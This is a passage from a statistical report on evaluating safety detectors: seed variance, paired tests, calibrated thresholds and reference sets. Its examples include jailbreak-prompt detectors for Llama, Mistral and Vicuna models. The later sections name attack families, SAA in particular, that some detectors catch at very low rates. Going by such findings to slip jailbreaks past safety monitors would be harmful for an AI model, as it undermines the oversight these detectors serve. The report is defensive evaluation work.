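Retraining a detector can also change its false-positive rate when the classifier and every test sample stay the same. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate, as the model writes, the risk that its response is harmful. This detector flags harmful outputs, not altered inputs, but it is evaluated with the same metrics as adversarial detectors.

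Garg and colleagues trained the detector with three seeds, each of which changed the split between training and validation data as well as the training itself. They kept the test set, the detector's settings and its codebook (a learned list of recurring activation patterns) fixed. The first test below has 1,441 safe responses and the second has 467, all from the language model Qwen3-8B. The ± values are standard deviations of the three runs, and the last column is the standard deviation we would expect if we drew new safe responses and kept the threshold fixed.

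| Test | AUROC | FPR | Expected SD of FPR from new safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.975 ± 0.001 | 3.5 ± 1.3% | 0.5 points |
| S-Eval | 0.984 ± 0.001 | 6.1 ± 2.8% | 1.1 points |

Every run was tested on the same safe responses, so new negatives can't have caused the variation in FPR. A likely cause is the fixed threshold of 0.5. If retraining raises all the scores a little, more safe responses cross 0.5, but the order of the scores stays the same and so does the AUROC. The main run on WildGuard had an FPR of 5.0%, which means the other two averaged about 2.8%. On the same safe responses, that is roughly 72 false alarms compared with 40.

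These figures probably understate the total variation. Garg and colleagues point out that they reused one codebook, so the runs don't include the variation from learning a new one. They also reused the detector settings, which they had chosen with an automated search on a single seed.

Some of the gaps between TRACE and Kelp, an earlier detector, are no larger than the variation across TRACE's repeated runs. On the completed WildGuard responses, Kelp has an F1-score of 0.839 and TRACE has 0.835, a gap of about one standard deviation of TRACE's results. While the model is still writing, TRACE leads by 0.837 to 0.803, more than five of its standard deviations. The table of repeated runs covers only TRACE, so Kelp's variation is unknown.

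### Comparing detectors on the same draws

When two detectors score the same inputs, part of their error is shared. A draw with many odd clean texts is likely to raise the FPR of both. If their results have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the gap between them is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}.$$

If each detector's score has a standard deviation of 3.1 points, as in the two-curve example, the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of 4.4 points when the detectors use separate draws. If they share draws and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the gap's standard deviation falls to 2.0 points.

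The reduction can be much larger for similar detectors. In one of the image tests by Szyc and colleagues, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 87.74 ± 0.42 over the ten trainings. FreeEnergy, which combines all the raw class scores instead of taking the highest, had 87.77 ± 0.42. The gap of 0.03 is real, though too small to matter in practice. It is much smaller than the ± 0.42 on each score, but FreeEnergy ranked first and MaxLogit second on all ten seeds. If neither were better, the same detector would score higher on all ten only about once in 500 experiments.

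An evaluator with the saved scores can test a gap with a paired bootstrap, which imitates new draws by resampling the existing test set:

1. Pick $n_0$ clean samples at random from the $n_0$ in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same with the $n_1$ attacks. Keep both detectors' scores for each input together.
2. Set each detector's threshold again on the resampled data, calculate the metric for both detectors, and record the gap.
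3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded gaps gives an approximate 95% interval for the true gap.

Keeping the original threshold in step 2 would omit the error from the threshold, which can be the larger part of the total error. If the test pairs attacked texts with their originals, as in Scenario 2, the evaluator should resample each original together with its attacked version.

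For AUROC, the paired test of DeLong and colleagues gives an answer without resampling. It uses the same placement values as the standard error for a single detector. For each input, subtract one detector's placement value from the other's. If $d_0^2$ and $d_1^2$ are the variances of these differences for the clean samples and the attacks, the standard error of the AUROC gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_0^2}{n_0}+\frac{d_1^2}{n_1}}.$$

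As an example, take the first draw of twenty scores and a second detector that gives the same scores except that it raises one attack from .35 to .42. Its AUROC is 0.96 instead of 0.95. The placement value of that attack rises by 0.1, as does that of the clean sample at .40, which the attack now outscores. All the other differences are zero, so both variances are 0.001 and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.001}{10}+\frac{0.001}{10}}\approx0.014.$$

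Treating the two results as coming from separate samples would give a standard error of 0.059, four times the paired one. The gap of 0.01 is smaller than even the paired standard error.

A different problem arises when an evaluator repeatedly splits one dataset into training and test parts, retrains both detectors each time, and applies an ordinary t-test to the gaps. The splits share data, so the gaps are correlated and the test is too optimistic. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, object that most significance tests ignore the variation due to the choice of training set. Their correction for $J$ random splits replaces the usual standard error, $S/\sqrt J$, with

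$$S\sqrt{\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}},$$

where $S$ is the standard deviation of the $J$ gaps.

As with overlapping draws, the correlation $\rho$ between splits shrinks the observed variance and leaves a shared error that averaging can't remove. Together, these add $\rho/(1-\rho)$ to the factor $1/J$ that multiplies the observed variance. The correction assumes that $\rho$ equals the share of data in the test part, so the added term becomes $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$. With ten splits and 10% of the data in each test part, the correction makes the standard error 1.45 times as large.

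If seeds only redraw $n$ test samples from a pool of $N$, the correlation between two seeds' results is $n/N$ for a metric that is a simple average, so the extra term is $n/(N-n)$. For ten draws of 500 from a pool of 1,000, the corrected standard error is $\sqrt{0.1+1}\,S$, more than three times the usual $\sqrt{0.1}\,S$.

Neither the bootstrap nor DeLong's test accounts for variation from retraining. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) gives an example from a hallucination detector for which lower scores are better. With one training seed, increasing the training data from 2,000 to 2,348 examples improved the score by 0.010, and an interval based on the test items excluded zero (0.001 to 0.020). With three new seeds, the improvement disappeared, and the average scores for all four training set sizes were between 0.0397 and 0.0407.

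### A two-point gap in the text benchmark

RDE has a higher AUROC than the rare-word baseline, FGWS, in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier that Yoo and colleagues tested. But at an FPR of 10%, FGWS has the higher TPR in five of the 30, all with the PWWS attack. The table gives the TPRs in percent, with standard errors over three seeds. Its last two columns give the Scenario 1 gap divided by its standard error, and the Scenario 2 gap.

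| Texts and classifier | FGWS | RDE | Gap | Gap / standard error | Gap in Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 88.2 ± 0.1 | 87.8 ± 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| AG-News, BERT | 91.0 ± 0.1 | 88.7 ± 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| AG-News, RoBERTa | 86.6 ± 0.4 | 84.5 ± 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| SST-2, BERT | 79.9 ± 0.6 | 54.3 ± 1.1 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 26.4 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 14.4 |

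For AG-News with RoBERTa, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{0.4^2+0.8^2}\approx0.89,$$

so an unpaired t-test gives $t=2.1/0.89\approx2.3$. A reader used to the rule of two standard errors might call this significant, but with three runs per detector the test has only four degrees of freedom and needs a $t$ of 2.78 at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.08, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 4.6 points. A version of the test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.10.

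The gaps on SST-2 are far larger than the seed variation and stay about the same size in Scenario 2. The three smaller gaps shrink or change sign in Scenario 2, as we might expect if they were partly due to chance.

Yoo and colleagues don't publish the results for each seed. If both detectors scored the same draws, those results would allow a paired test, but three pairs leave only two degrees of freedom, so $t$ would have to reach 4.30 for the gap to be significant. The standard error of the gap would then have to be below 0.49, which requires a correlation above 0.88 between the two detectors' results. FGWS uses word frequencies and RDE uses the classifier's features, so there is no strong reason to expect a correlation that high.

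The saved scores for each text would be more useful. Suppose the test has 1,800 attacks, which is plausible for this dataset and attack. If the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 25% of attacks, and the gap would have a standard error of 1.2 points. If they disagreed on only 10%, the standard error would be 0.7 points, about a third of the 2.1-point gap. These figures leave out the error from setting the thresholds on the clean texts, which a paired bootstrap would include.

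Which detector comes out ahead also depends on the metric. On AG-News with RoBERTa and PWWS, RDE has an AUROC of 93.9 ± 0.2 and FGWS has 87.9 ± 0.3. This 6-point gap is about 17 times its standard error. The same three seeds are therefore enough to show that RDE ranks texts better overall, but not to show which detector catches more attacks at a 10% FPR.

Three seeds are rarely enough to show whether a small gap between two detectors exceeds seed variation. With three paired results, the 95% interval extends 2.5 standard deviations of the gap on either side of the mean gap, compared with 0.7 for ten. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared variants of an image-recognition system on three seeds and found a gap in accuracy of 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.82. The interval includes zero, but it is too wide to show that the two variants perform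 equally well.

A ranking from one seed is even less reliable. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared two defences, RepNoise and BECON, that try to stop people from retraining an open model for harmful purposes. On the first seed, RepNoise had the better (lower) harmfulness score, 15.7 against 27.5. On the next two, it scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed below 25. The averages favour BECON by 6.8 points, but RepNoise varies so much between seeds that this gap is smaller than its standard error of 8.6.

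### Picking the best seed

All of these tests assume that the evaluator didn't choose the seeds by their results. If someone runs $K$ seeds and reports only the best, the result is better than average even when nothing else has changed. For results that follow a bell curve, the expected gain in standard deviations is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of it below $x$. The factor $\Phi(x)^{K-1}$ is the probability that all the other seeds did worse. The integral comes to 0.85 for three seeds, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

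The table applies these gains to the two-curve example, with 500 samples per class and the same detector throughout. All figures are percentages.

| Metric | True value | Best of 3 seeds | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 92.0 | 92.7 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| FPR at 90% TPR | 24.0 | 21.4 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 36.7 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 51.5 |

An evaluator who runs 50 seeds and reports only the best can cut the reported FPR from 24% to 17% without improving the detector. If another, equally good detector is run once on its own draw, the best of the 50 runs will beat it 50 times out of 51.

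Running both detectors on the same seed can still give a misleading gap if the evaluator chose that seed because its gap was large. In the example above, sharing draws reduced the standard deviation of the gap to 2.0 points, but the seed most favorable to one detector, out of 50, would still put it about 4.5 points ahead of an equally good detector.

The gain from a lucky seed disappears on new test samples if the seed only chose the test samples, but part of it remains if the seed also controlled the classifier's training. In the example with three trainings and three draws, the standard deviation was 6.4 points, so the best of 50 runs would have an FPR about 14 points below average. The same classifier would keep about 12.5 of those points on new test samples, because training caused 88% of the variance. Retraining it from the published recipe with a new seed would, on average, eliminate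 the whole gain.

A seed that scores well on one test set does not always score well on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports Jordan's 2023 finding that classifiers with higher accuracy on one test set did no better on average on another, with a correlation of only 3.1%. The paper itself measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out any successful small attack. This share had a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds. Its correlation between test sets was 96.3% in one case and 45.5% in another, so some of the differences between those models carried over.

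Choosing when to stop training can inflate results in the same way as choosing a seed. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examined detectors of unusual graphs whose evaluators had used the test labels to choose the best stopping point. It took the best stopping point from one seed and applied it to another. For two detectors, SIGNET and GOOD-D, this gave worse results than using the model from the end of training.

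## What happens when clean samples also build the score or set the threshold?

If the clean samples used to build the score or set the threshold happen to be unrepresentative, the resulting error stays with the detector for as long as it is in use. A larger test set can help measure that error but can't remove it.

### How far a calibrated threshold can miss its target

Suppose an operator wants to flag 5% of clean inputs and has 200 clean calibration scores. Sorted from lowest to highest, the scores divide the range into 201 gaps, and a new clean score from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of them. If the threshold is the 191st score, ten gaps lie above it, so the realized FPR averages 10/201, just under 5%.

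That is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. In any one set, some gaps happen to be wider than others and receive more of the fresh scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the exact distribution. With $n$ calibration scores and a target of $\alpha$,

$$\text{realized FPR}\sim\text{Beta}(\ell,\;n+1-\ell),\qquad \ell=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor,$$

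where $\ell$ is the number of gaps above the threshold. The mean is $p=\ell/(n+1)$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(n+2)}$.

Nothing in this formula depends on the detector. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the method uses only the ranks of the scores, so as long as there are no ties, we can treat the scores as uniformly distributed. The spread is therefore the same for a good detector and a useless one:

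| Calibration samples | Target FPR | Distribution | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of realized FPRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | Beta(10, 191) | 1.5 points | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 200 | 1% | Beta(2, 199) | 0.7 points | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 5% | Beta(50, 951) | 0.7 points | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | Beta(10, 991) | 0.3 points | 0.5% to 1.7% |

A target false-positive rate of 1% needs far more data than a target of 5% for the same relative precision. With 200 samples, the threshold for 1% is the second-highest calibration score, so one unusual prompt can change it substantially. With fewer than 99 samples, $\ell$ is zero and no finite threshold can guarantee an average false-positive rate of 1%.

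How the evaluator defines a percentile also matters in small samples. If the threshold is the 190th of 200 clean scores in ascending order, exactly 5% of those scores lie above it, but the realized FPR on new clean samples averages 5.5%. This is because the 200 scores create 201 gaps, a new clean score is equally likely to fall in any of them, and 11 of them are above the threshold.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee covers only the mean of the beta distribution, while the tail determines how often an operator gets a bad calibration set. Bates and colleagues describe a company that buys one expensive set of clean data and builds its detector on it. A guarantee that holds on average over many such companies offers little protection to one with an unlucky set. Bates and colleagues therefore construct a stricter rule whose guarantee holds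 for a chosen share of companies, at every threshold at once.

For a single target, the beta distribution is enough to calculate a stricter threshold. To be 95% sure that the realized FPR is at most 5%, an operator with 200 samples can leave only four calibration scores above the threshold instead of nine. The FPR then averages 2.5%, but the detector misses more attacks. With 1,000 samples, the FPR averages 3.9%.

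A test adds sampling error of its own. Bates and colleagues show that sharing a calibration set gives the results for any two clean test inputs a correlation of $1/(n+2)$. It follows that an FPR measured on $m$ test samples has a variance of about

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac1m+\frac1{n+2}\right).$$

With 200 calibration samples, 500 test samples and a 5% target false-positive rate, the measured false-positive rate has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Most of that variation comes from the calibration set.

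### Resampling the calibration set

Yun and colleagues measured this effect for their image detector. They fitted its components on 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used another 5,000 to put its two component scores on a common scale. They split the 10,000 test images evenly into calibration and evaluation sets. They drew 100 random subsets of each size from the calibration set, set a 5% threshold on each subset, and measured each threshold's FPR on the same evaluation images.

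The table adds the standard deviation that the beta distribution predicts, reduced to allow for the limited pool of 5,000 images.

| Calibration images | Realized FPR, mean ± SD | Predicted SD | 95th percentile of realized FPRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25 ± 2.00% | 2.13 | 8.32% |
| 250 | 5.04 ± 1.17% | 1.31 | 7.04% |
| 500 | 5.50 ± 0.89% | 0.92 | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31 ± 0.59% | 0.62 | 6.20% |
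| 2,500 | 5.51 ± 0.25% | 0.31 | 5.76% |
| 5,000 | 5.58% | 0 | 5.58% |

The measured spreads are close to the predictions. With 100 calibration images, one in twenty thresholds gives an FPR above 8.3%, even though the calibration and evaluation images come from the same source.

The mean settles near 5.5% instead of 5% because every row uses the same calibration pool and the same evaluation images. Across fresh splits of this size, the result with all 5,000 calibration images would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so chance could easily produce 5.58%. Yun and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.98% to 6.25% for this result, but this type of interval includes only the error from the evaluation images.

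They also varied the sample size in a related analysis of 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, where the clean sample affected the scaling of the score as well as the threshold. Going from 100 to 10,000 clean samples cut the average FPR from 6.1% to 4.95% and raised the average detection rate from 83.9% to 88.7%. With 250 samples, the average detection rate was already 87.4%. This analysis compares each altered image with its clean original, which a deployed detector wouldn't have.

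### Clean inputs from another source

The beta distribution applies only if the calibration samples and the later inputs come from the same source. When the source changes, more calibration data doesn't help, because the threshold still settles on the value that is correct for the original source.

Yun and colleagues set a 5% threshold on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and applied it to altered but unattacked ones. They then set a new threshold for each kind of alteration, keeping the rest of the detector the same.

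| Alteration | FPR at the original threshold | FPR at a new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Blurring | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Changed brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Changed contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |

The original threshold flags nearly four in five pixelated images as attacks, and a new threshold fixes that completely. But a new threshold can fix the false alarms of any detector, including one that can't tell a pixelated image from an attack. The detector's usefulness depends on how many attacks it still catches at the new threshold, and these results cover only false alarms.

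Their analysis of 12 combinations does include detection rates. A threshold set only on cropped images caught 96% of attacks, but it flagged 27% of mirrored images and 22% of noisy ones. A threshold set only on noisy images caught 80% of attacks and flagged 66% of cropped images. Pooling all three kinds caught 88% of attacks, eight percentage points fewer than using crops alone, but brought the FPR for each kind to between 4.3% and 5.6%.

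### Clean samples that build the score

A reference set changes the scores as well as the threshold, so it can change which inputs rank as more suspicious than others, and therefore the AUROC.

An early experiment in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina, 2020) suggests how large the effect can be. The paper calls its clean data a calibration set, but this report calls it a reference set because it is used to build the score. The paper's detector averages the clean features of each class, projects a new image into several random low-dimensional spaces, and checks whether the nearest class average is the same in all of them. The paper compares this detector with versions of the Mahalanobis and LID detectors trained without attacked images.

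With 400 clean CIFAR-10 images as the reference set, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.55 against projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step version of the fast gradient attack. That is little better than guessing. With ten times as many clean images, its AUROC rose to 0.86, while Drenkow and colleagues' own detector went from 0.964 to 0.966 and LID stayed at 0.525.

A simple explanation for the Mahalanobis result is that 400 images are too few to determine a covariance matrix for 512 features, so the detector can't invert the matrix properly. On another classifier with the small reference set, the detector's AUROC was exactly 0.500 against all six attacks, which looks more like a failed calculation than a weak detector. Drenkow and colleagues' detector uses class averages, which are much easier to estimate.

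The comparison is flawed because the extra images came from the classifier's own training set, so the source of the clean data changed along with the amount. Drenkow and colleagues conclude that the other detectors get stronger with more data, but LID improved greatly only against random noise. Its AUROC stayed below 0.6 against every other attack.

Some methods use the same clean samples to build the score and set the threshold. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding poisoned training images, which an attacker plants so that a model learns a hidden trigger. This is a different problem from detecting attacked inputs, but it shows what can go wrong when using the same samples for both purposes. The method rebuilds each suspect image's features as a weighted mixture of the features of clean reference images from the same class, then examines what the mixture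 does not reproduce. It also uses the reference images' scores to set the threshold.

A reference image could be rebuilt perfectly from itself, which would make clean images look cleaner than they are and put the threshold too low. Yang and colleagues therefore leave each reference image out when they compute its own score. If the $m$ scores for a class have mean $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the threshold is

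$$\bar s+t_{0.99,\,m-1}\;\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac1m},$$

where $t_{0.99,\,m-1}$ is the 99th percentile of Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in $\hat\sigma$. With 30 reference images per class, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With three, it is 8.0.

Such a high threshold would miss many poisoned images, and Yang and colleagues found that very small reference sets hurt detection. They varied the number of references per class from 3 to 50. The detection rate levelled off at around 30 references, but false alarms kept falling as the sets grew. They averaged ten runs for each result but left out the variance because they considered it small, so readers can't check how much the variance depended on the number of references.

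### Jailbreak detectors with a curated threshold

Tehabsim and colleagues examined both roles of clean data in detectors of jailbreak prompts. They tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known benign and malicious prompts.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe examples.
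- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for MTK's 1,600 reference prompts.

The study also included windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable the text of a prompt is and needs no reference set. The models were Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, all with seven or eight billion parameters, and the attacks came from twelve published families.

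MTK's score depends on the order of its reference prompts. At each layer of the model, it sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and finds the $k$ nearest benign ones. If $m_j$ malicious prompts are closer than the $j$-th nearest benign one, the feature for layer $\ell$ is

$$r_\ell=\frac{k+1}{2}+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}m_j.$$

The value $r_\ell$ is the average position of those $k$ benign prompts in the sorted list. If $k=3$ and the list begins benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious, benign, the benign prompts are in positions 1, 3 and 6, and $r_\ell$ is 3.33. If the first three prompts were all benign, $r_\ell$ would be 2. An isolation forest, which uses random splits to find unusual points, then scores how far the sequence of $r_\ell$ values across the layers departs from the benign pattern.

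Tehabsim and colleagues set the curated threshold by calibrating each detector to a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions. MTK's FPR stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On 500 prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users, it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. With 200 calibration prompts and 500 test prompts from the same source, Tehabsim and colleagues expected the FPR to exceed about 9% in only one test in twenty. Most combinations of detector and model exceeded that limit, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. They also calibrated MTK on samples of ToxicChat no larger than the Dolly set, and the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the problem was the source of the calibration prompts rather than their number.

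The other detectors also had high FPRs on ToxicChat, at 12% to 20% for the linear probe, 8% to 30% for GradSafe and 12% to 17% for windowed perplexity. HiddenDetect exceeded 5% on three of the four models. On WildChat, another collection of real-user prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so a few mislabelled attacks don't explain the result.

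For MTK and the linear probe, Dolly also supplied 300 of the 800 benign reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues removed those prompts from the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts could still resemble them and get unusually low scores. This can't fully explain why the detectors flagged too many real prompts, because windowed perplexity has no reference set and did so too.

These results show what happens when an operator calibrates on Dolly. They don't prove that MTK's published FPR was wrong, because the original evaluation also used ToxicChat and described calibration on part of it. The released code doesn't include that calibration step, so Tehabsim and colleagues couldn't reproduce it exactly.

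### What recalibration costs

Calibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Deviations of that size are normal because the standard deviation for these sample sizes is about 1.2 points. Thresholds transferred imperfectly between ToxicChat and WildChat, but better than from Dolly to either.

The higher thresholds let more attacks through. Averaged over the four models, the linear probe's detection rate fell from 84% to 57%, and GradSafe's fell from 78% to 53%. MTK caught 39 of the 42 nanoGCG prompts for Llama-2 (93%) with the Dolly threshold, close to the 95% in its original evaluation, but only 18 (43%) with the ToxicChat threshold.

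MTK's detection rate averaged between 55% and 74% over the twelve families but varied greatly among them. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the TPR at the 5% threshold set on ToxicChat.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
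| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |

On Llama-2, MTK separates SAA prompts from clean prompts slightly better than it separates PAIR prompts, but it catches 11% of SAA prompts, compared with 77% of PAIR prompts. If clean and attack scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.942 would give a TPR of about 72% at a 5% FPR. But most SAA prompts have scores clustered just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly catches all of them and raises the measured FPR from 5.4% to 7.6%, or 11 more false alarms among 500 clean test prompts.

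With a small calibration set, the chance selection of prompts could easily cause a shift of that size. When a threshold is set for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts, the beta distribution gives about a 6% chance that the realized rate is above 7.6%. An evaluator whose set produced such a high rate might report that MTK catches every SAA attack on Llama-2, when a typical calibration set would lead to the opposite conclusion. On Llama-3, by contrast, Tehabsim and colleagues describe the failure to catch SAA as stable.

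The released SAA prompts all share one underlying request, so they are nearly alike and should get similar scores. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a second set with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% of these attacks on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. When they removed part of the attack but kept the requests, the rates on Llama-2 and Llama-3 rose to 93.5% and 96.9%.

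The same weakness appeared in other detectors. At the 5% threshold, 11 of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model had at least one attack family with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20%, counting only families with at least 50 prompts. Without SAA, the count was still 9. At a 1% target, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over attack families, and MTK caught between 12.5% and 36.9%.

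Some failures were ranking errors that no threshold could fix. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 for SAA, so it almost always scored the attack as less suspicious than a clean prompt. Windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models but did badly against attacks written in fluent language.

All these rates count attack prompts that the detector flagged, not harmful answers that it prevented. Several detectors needed changes before they would run on every model, so the results are a poor basis for ranking them. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the detectors, and an attacker who did could evade them more often.

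### Fifty reference sets

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how much MTK depends on its reference set by repeating the released evaluation with seeds 0 to 49, plus the developers' chosen seed for each model if it fell outside that range. Average AUROC changed relatively little, but detection of individual families changed much more. In every run, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had a TPR below 20%.

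On Mistral, the share of SAA prompts that MTK caught ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The 100% in the table above came from the developers' chosen seed.

Each new seed also changes the sampled attack prompts and the isolation forest. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that kept both fixed and changed only the reference set, with a new threshold for each set. SAA detection on Mistral still ranged from 0% to 100% on the same prompts, depending on the reference set.

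When a family's scores are close together, a small shift in those scores relative to the threshold can change the measured rate from 0% to 100%. Either a new reference set or a new sample of calibration prompts can cause such a shift, so the extremes don't show that the reference set is usually the largest source of error. Tehabsim and colleagues caution that the variation between reference sets didn't consistently exceed the uncertainty from sampling the prompts. The redraws show that detection is sensitive to the reference set, but not that choosing a better one would make the measured rates reliable.

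The original paper, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), by contrast reports ± values on Vicuna of at most 0.005 for PAIR, PAP, SAA, TAP and Zulu, and 0.001 for the average. A reader who took those values as the total uncertainty wouldn't expect a new reference set to change the results much.

The developers' chosen seeds were also unusually favourable. By average AUROC, the chosen seed ranked second among 50 runs for Llama-2, and first for Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why. Four seeds picked without regard to performance would be very unlikely to rank so high, but we can't tell from the ranks whether someone compared seeds or adjusted other settings with the seeds fixed. Either way, a new reference set will probably give a lower AUROC than the released one.

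### Replacing reference prompts on purpose

Random redraws change hundreds of reference prompts at once, so they don't show which ones matter. Tehabsim and colleagues also ran a controlled test, replacing 200 of the 600 malicious reference prompts that MTK takes from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The control condition used other ordinary prompts from the same dataset as replacements. The targeted condition used prompts that resembled SAA attacks but didn't overlap with the SAA test prompts. Two more conditions used shuffled and random variants of these prompts.

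The size of the reference set and the positions of the replacements stayed the same. Tehabsim and colleagues refitted the isolation forest and reset the 5% threshold each time. Each cell gives the TPR for SAA, then the mean TPR for the other eleven families, both averaged over three reference sets.

| Replacement prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
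| Ordinary | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| SAA-like | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |
| SAA-like, shuffled | 67.0%, 57.0% | 100%, 72.8% | 33.9%, 12.0% | 100%, 44.7% |
| SAA-like, random | 37.6%, 58.6% | 100%, 76.2% | 0.0%, 13.8% | 100%, 42.1% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA detection rises from about 1% or less to 100%, while ordinary replacements have almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the content of the reference set caused the change.

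MTK's formula explains why such a change is possible. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts originally had fewer malicious references ahead of their nearest benign reference than even ordinary benign prompts did. The isolation forest detects departures from the benign pattern in any direction, not malice itself. Adding SAA-like prompts to the malicious references puts some of those references close to the SAA attacks, which raises $r_\ell$ and can make the pattern unusual enough to flag.

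The gain on SAA came with worse detection of other attack families. On Vicuna, their average TPR fell from 56% to between 42% and 49%, and on Llama-3 it fell by 2 to 6 points. On Mistral, it fell from 47% to between 10% and 14%, and SAA detection didn't improve. An operator who added examples of a newly discovered attack to Mistral's reference set could therefore lose most of the protection against older attacks.

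The smaller differences in the table are less certain because each cell averages only three reference sets. On Llama-2, the SAA-like prompts lowered the average for the other families by 2 to 5 points, but ordinary replacements lowered it by more. On Mistral, a single reference set can give an SAA result anywhere from 0% to 100%, so an average of 32% instead of 44% may mean very little. The collapse in the other families on Mistral is much too large to dismiss, since ordinary replacements lowered the average by only 5.5 points.

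Even a few misformatted reference prompts can affect the ranking. Tehabsim and colleagues found three among the 1,600 reference prompts for Llama-2, and these often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 reference sets, the AUROC for SAA rose with the number of misformatted prompts the seed selected (a rank correlation of 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC, while replacing ordinary prompts had a much smaller effect. They showed this only on Llama-2, and the misformatted prompts mainly affected the AUROC rather than the low detection rate at the 5% threshold.

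## How should negatives and seed variance be reported?

To judge a detector's results, a reader needs to know which clean samples the researchers used, how many there were, and what changed from one run to the next. Papers often leave out at least one of these. The six papers below, all from 2026, are examples of current reporting, but the sample is too small to show how common each practice is.

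### Six papers from 2026

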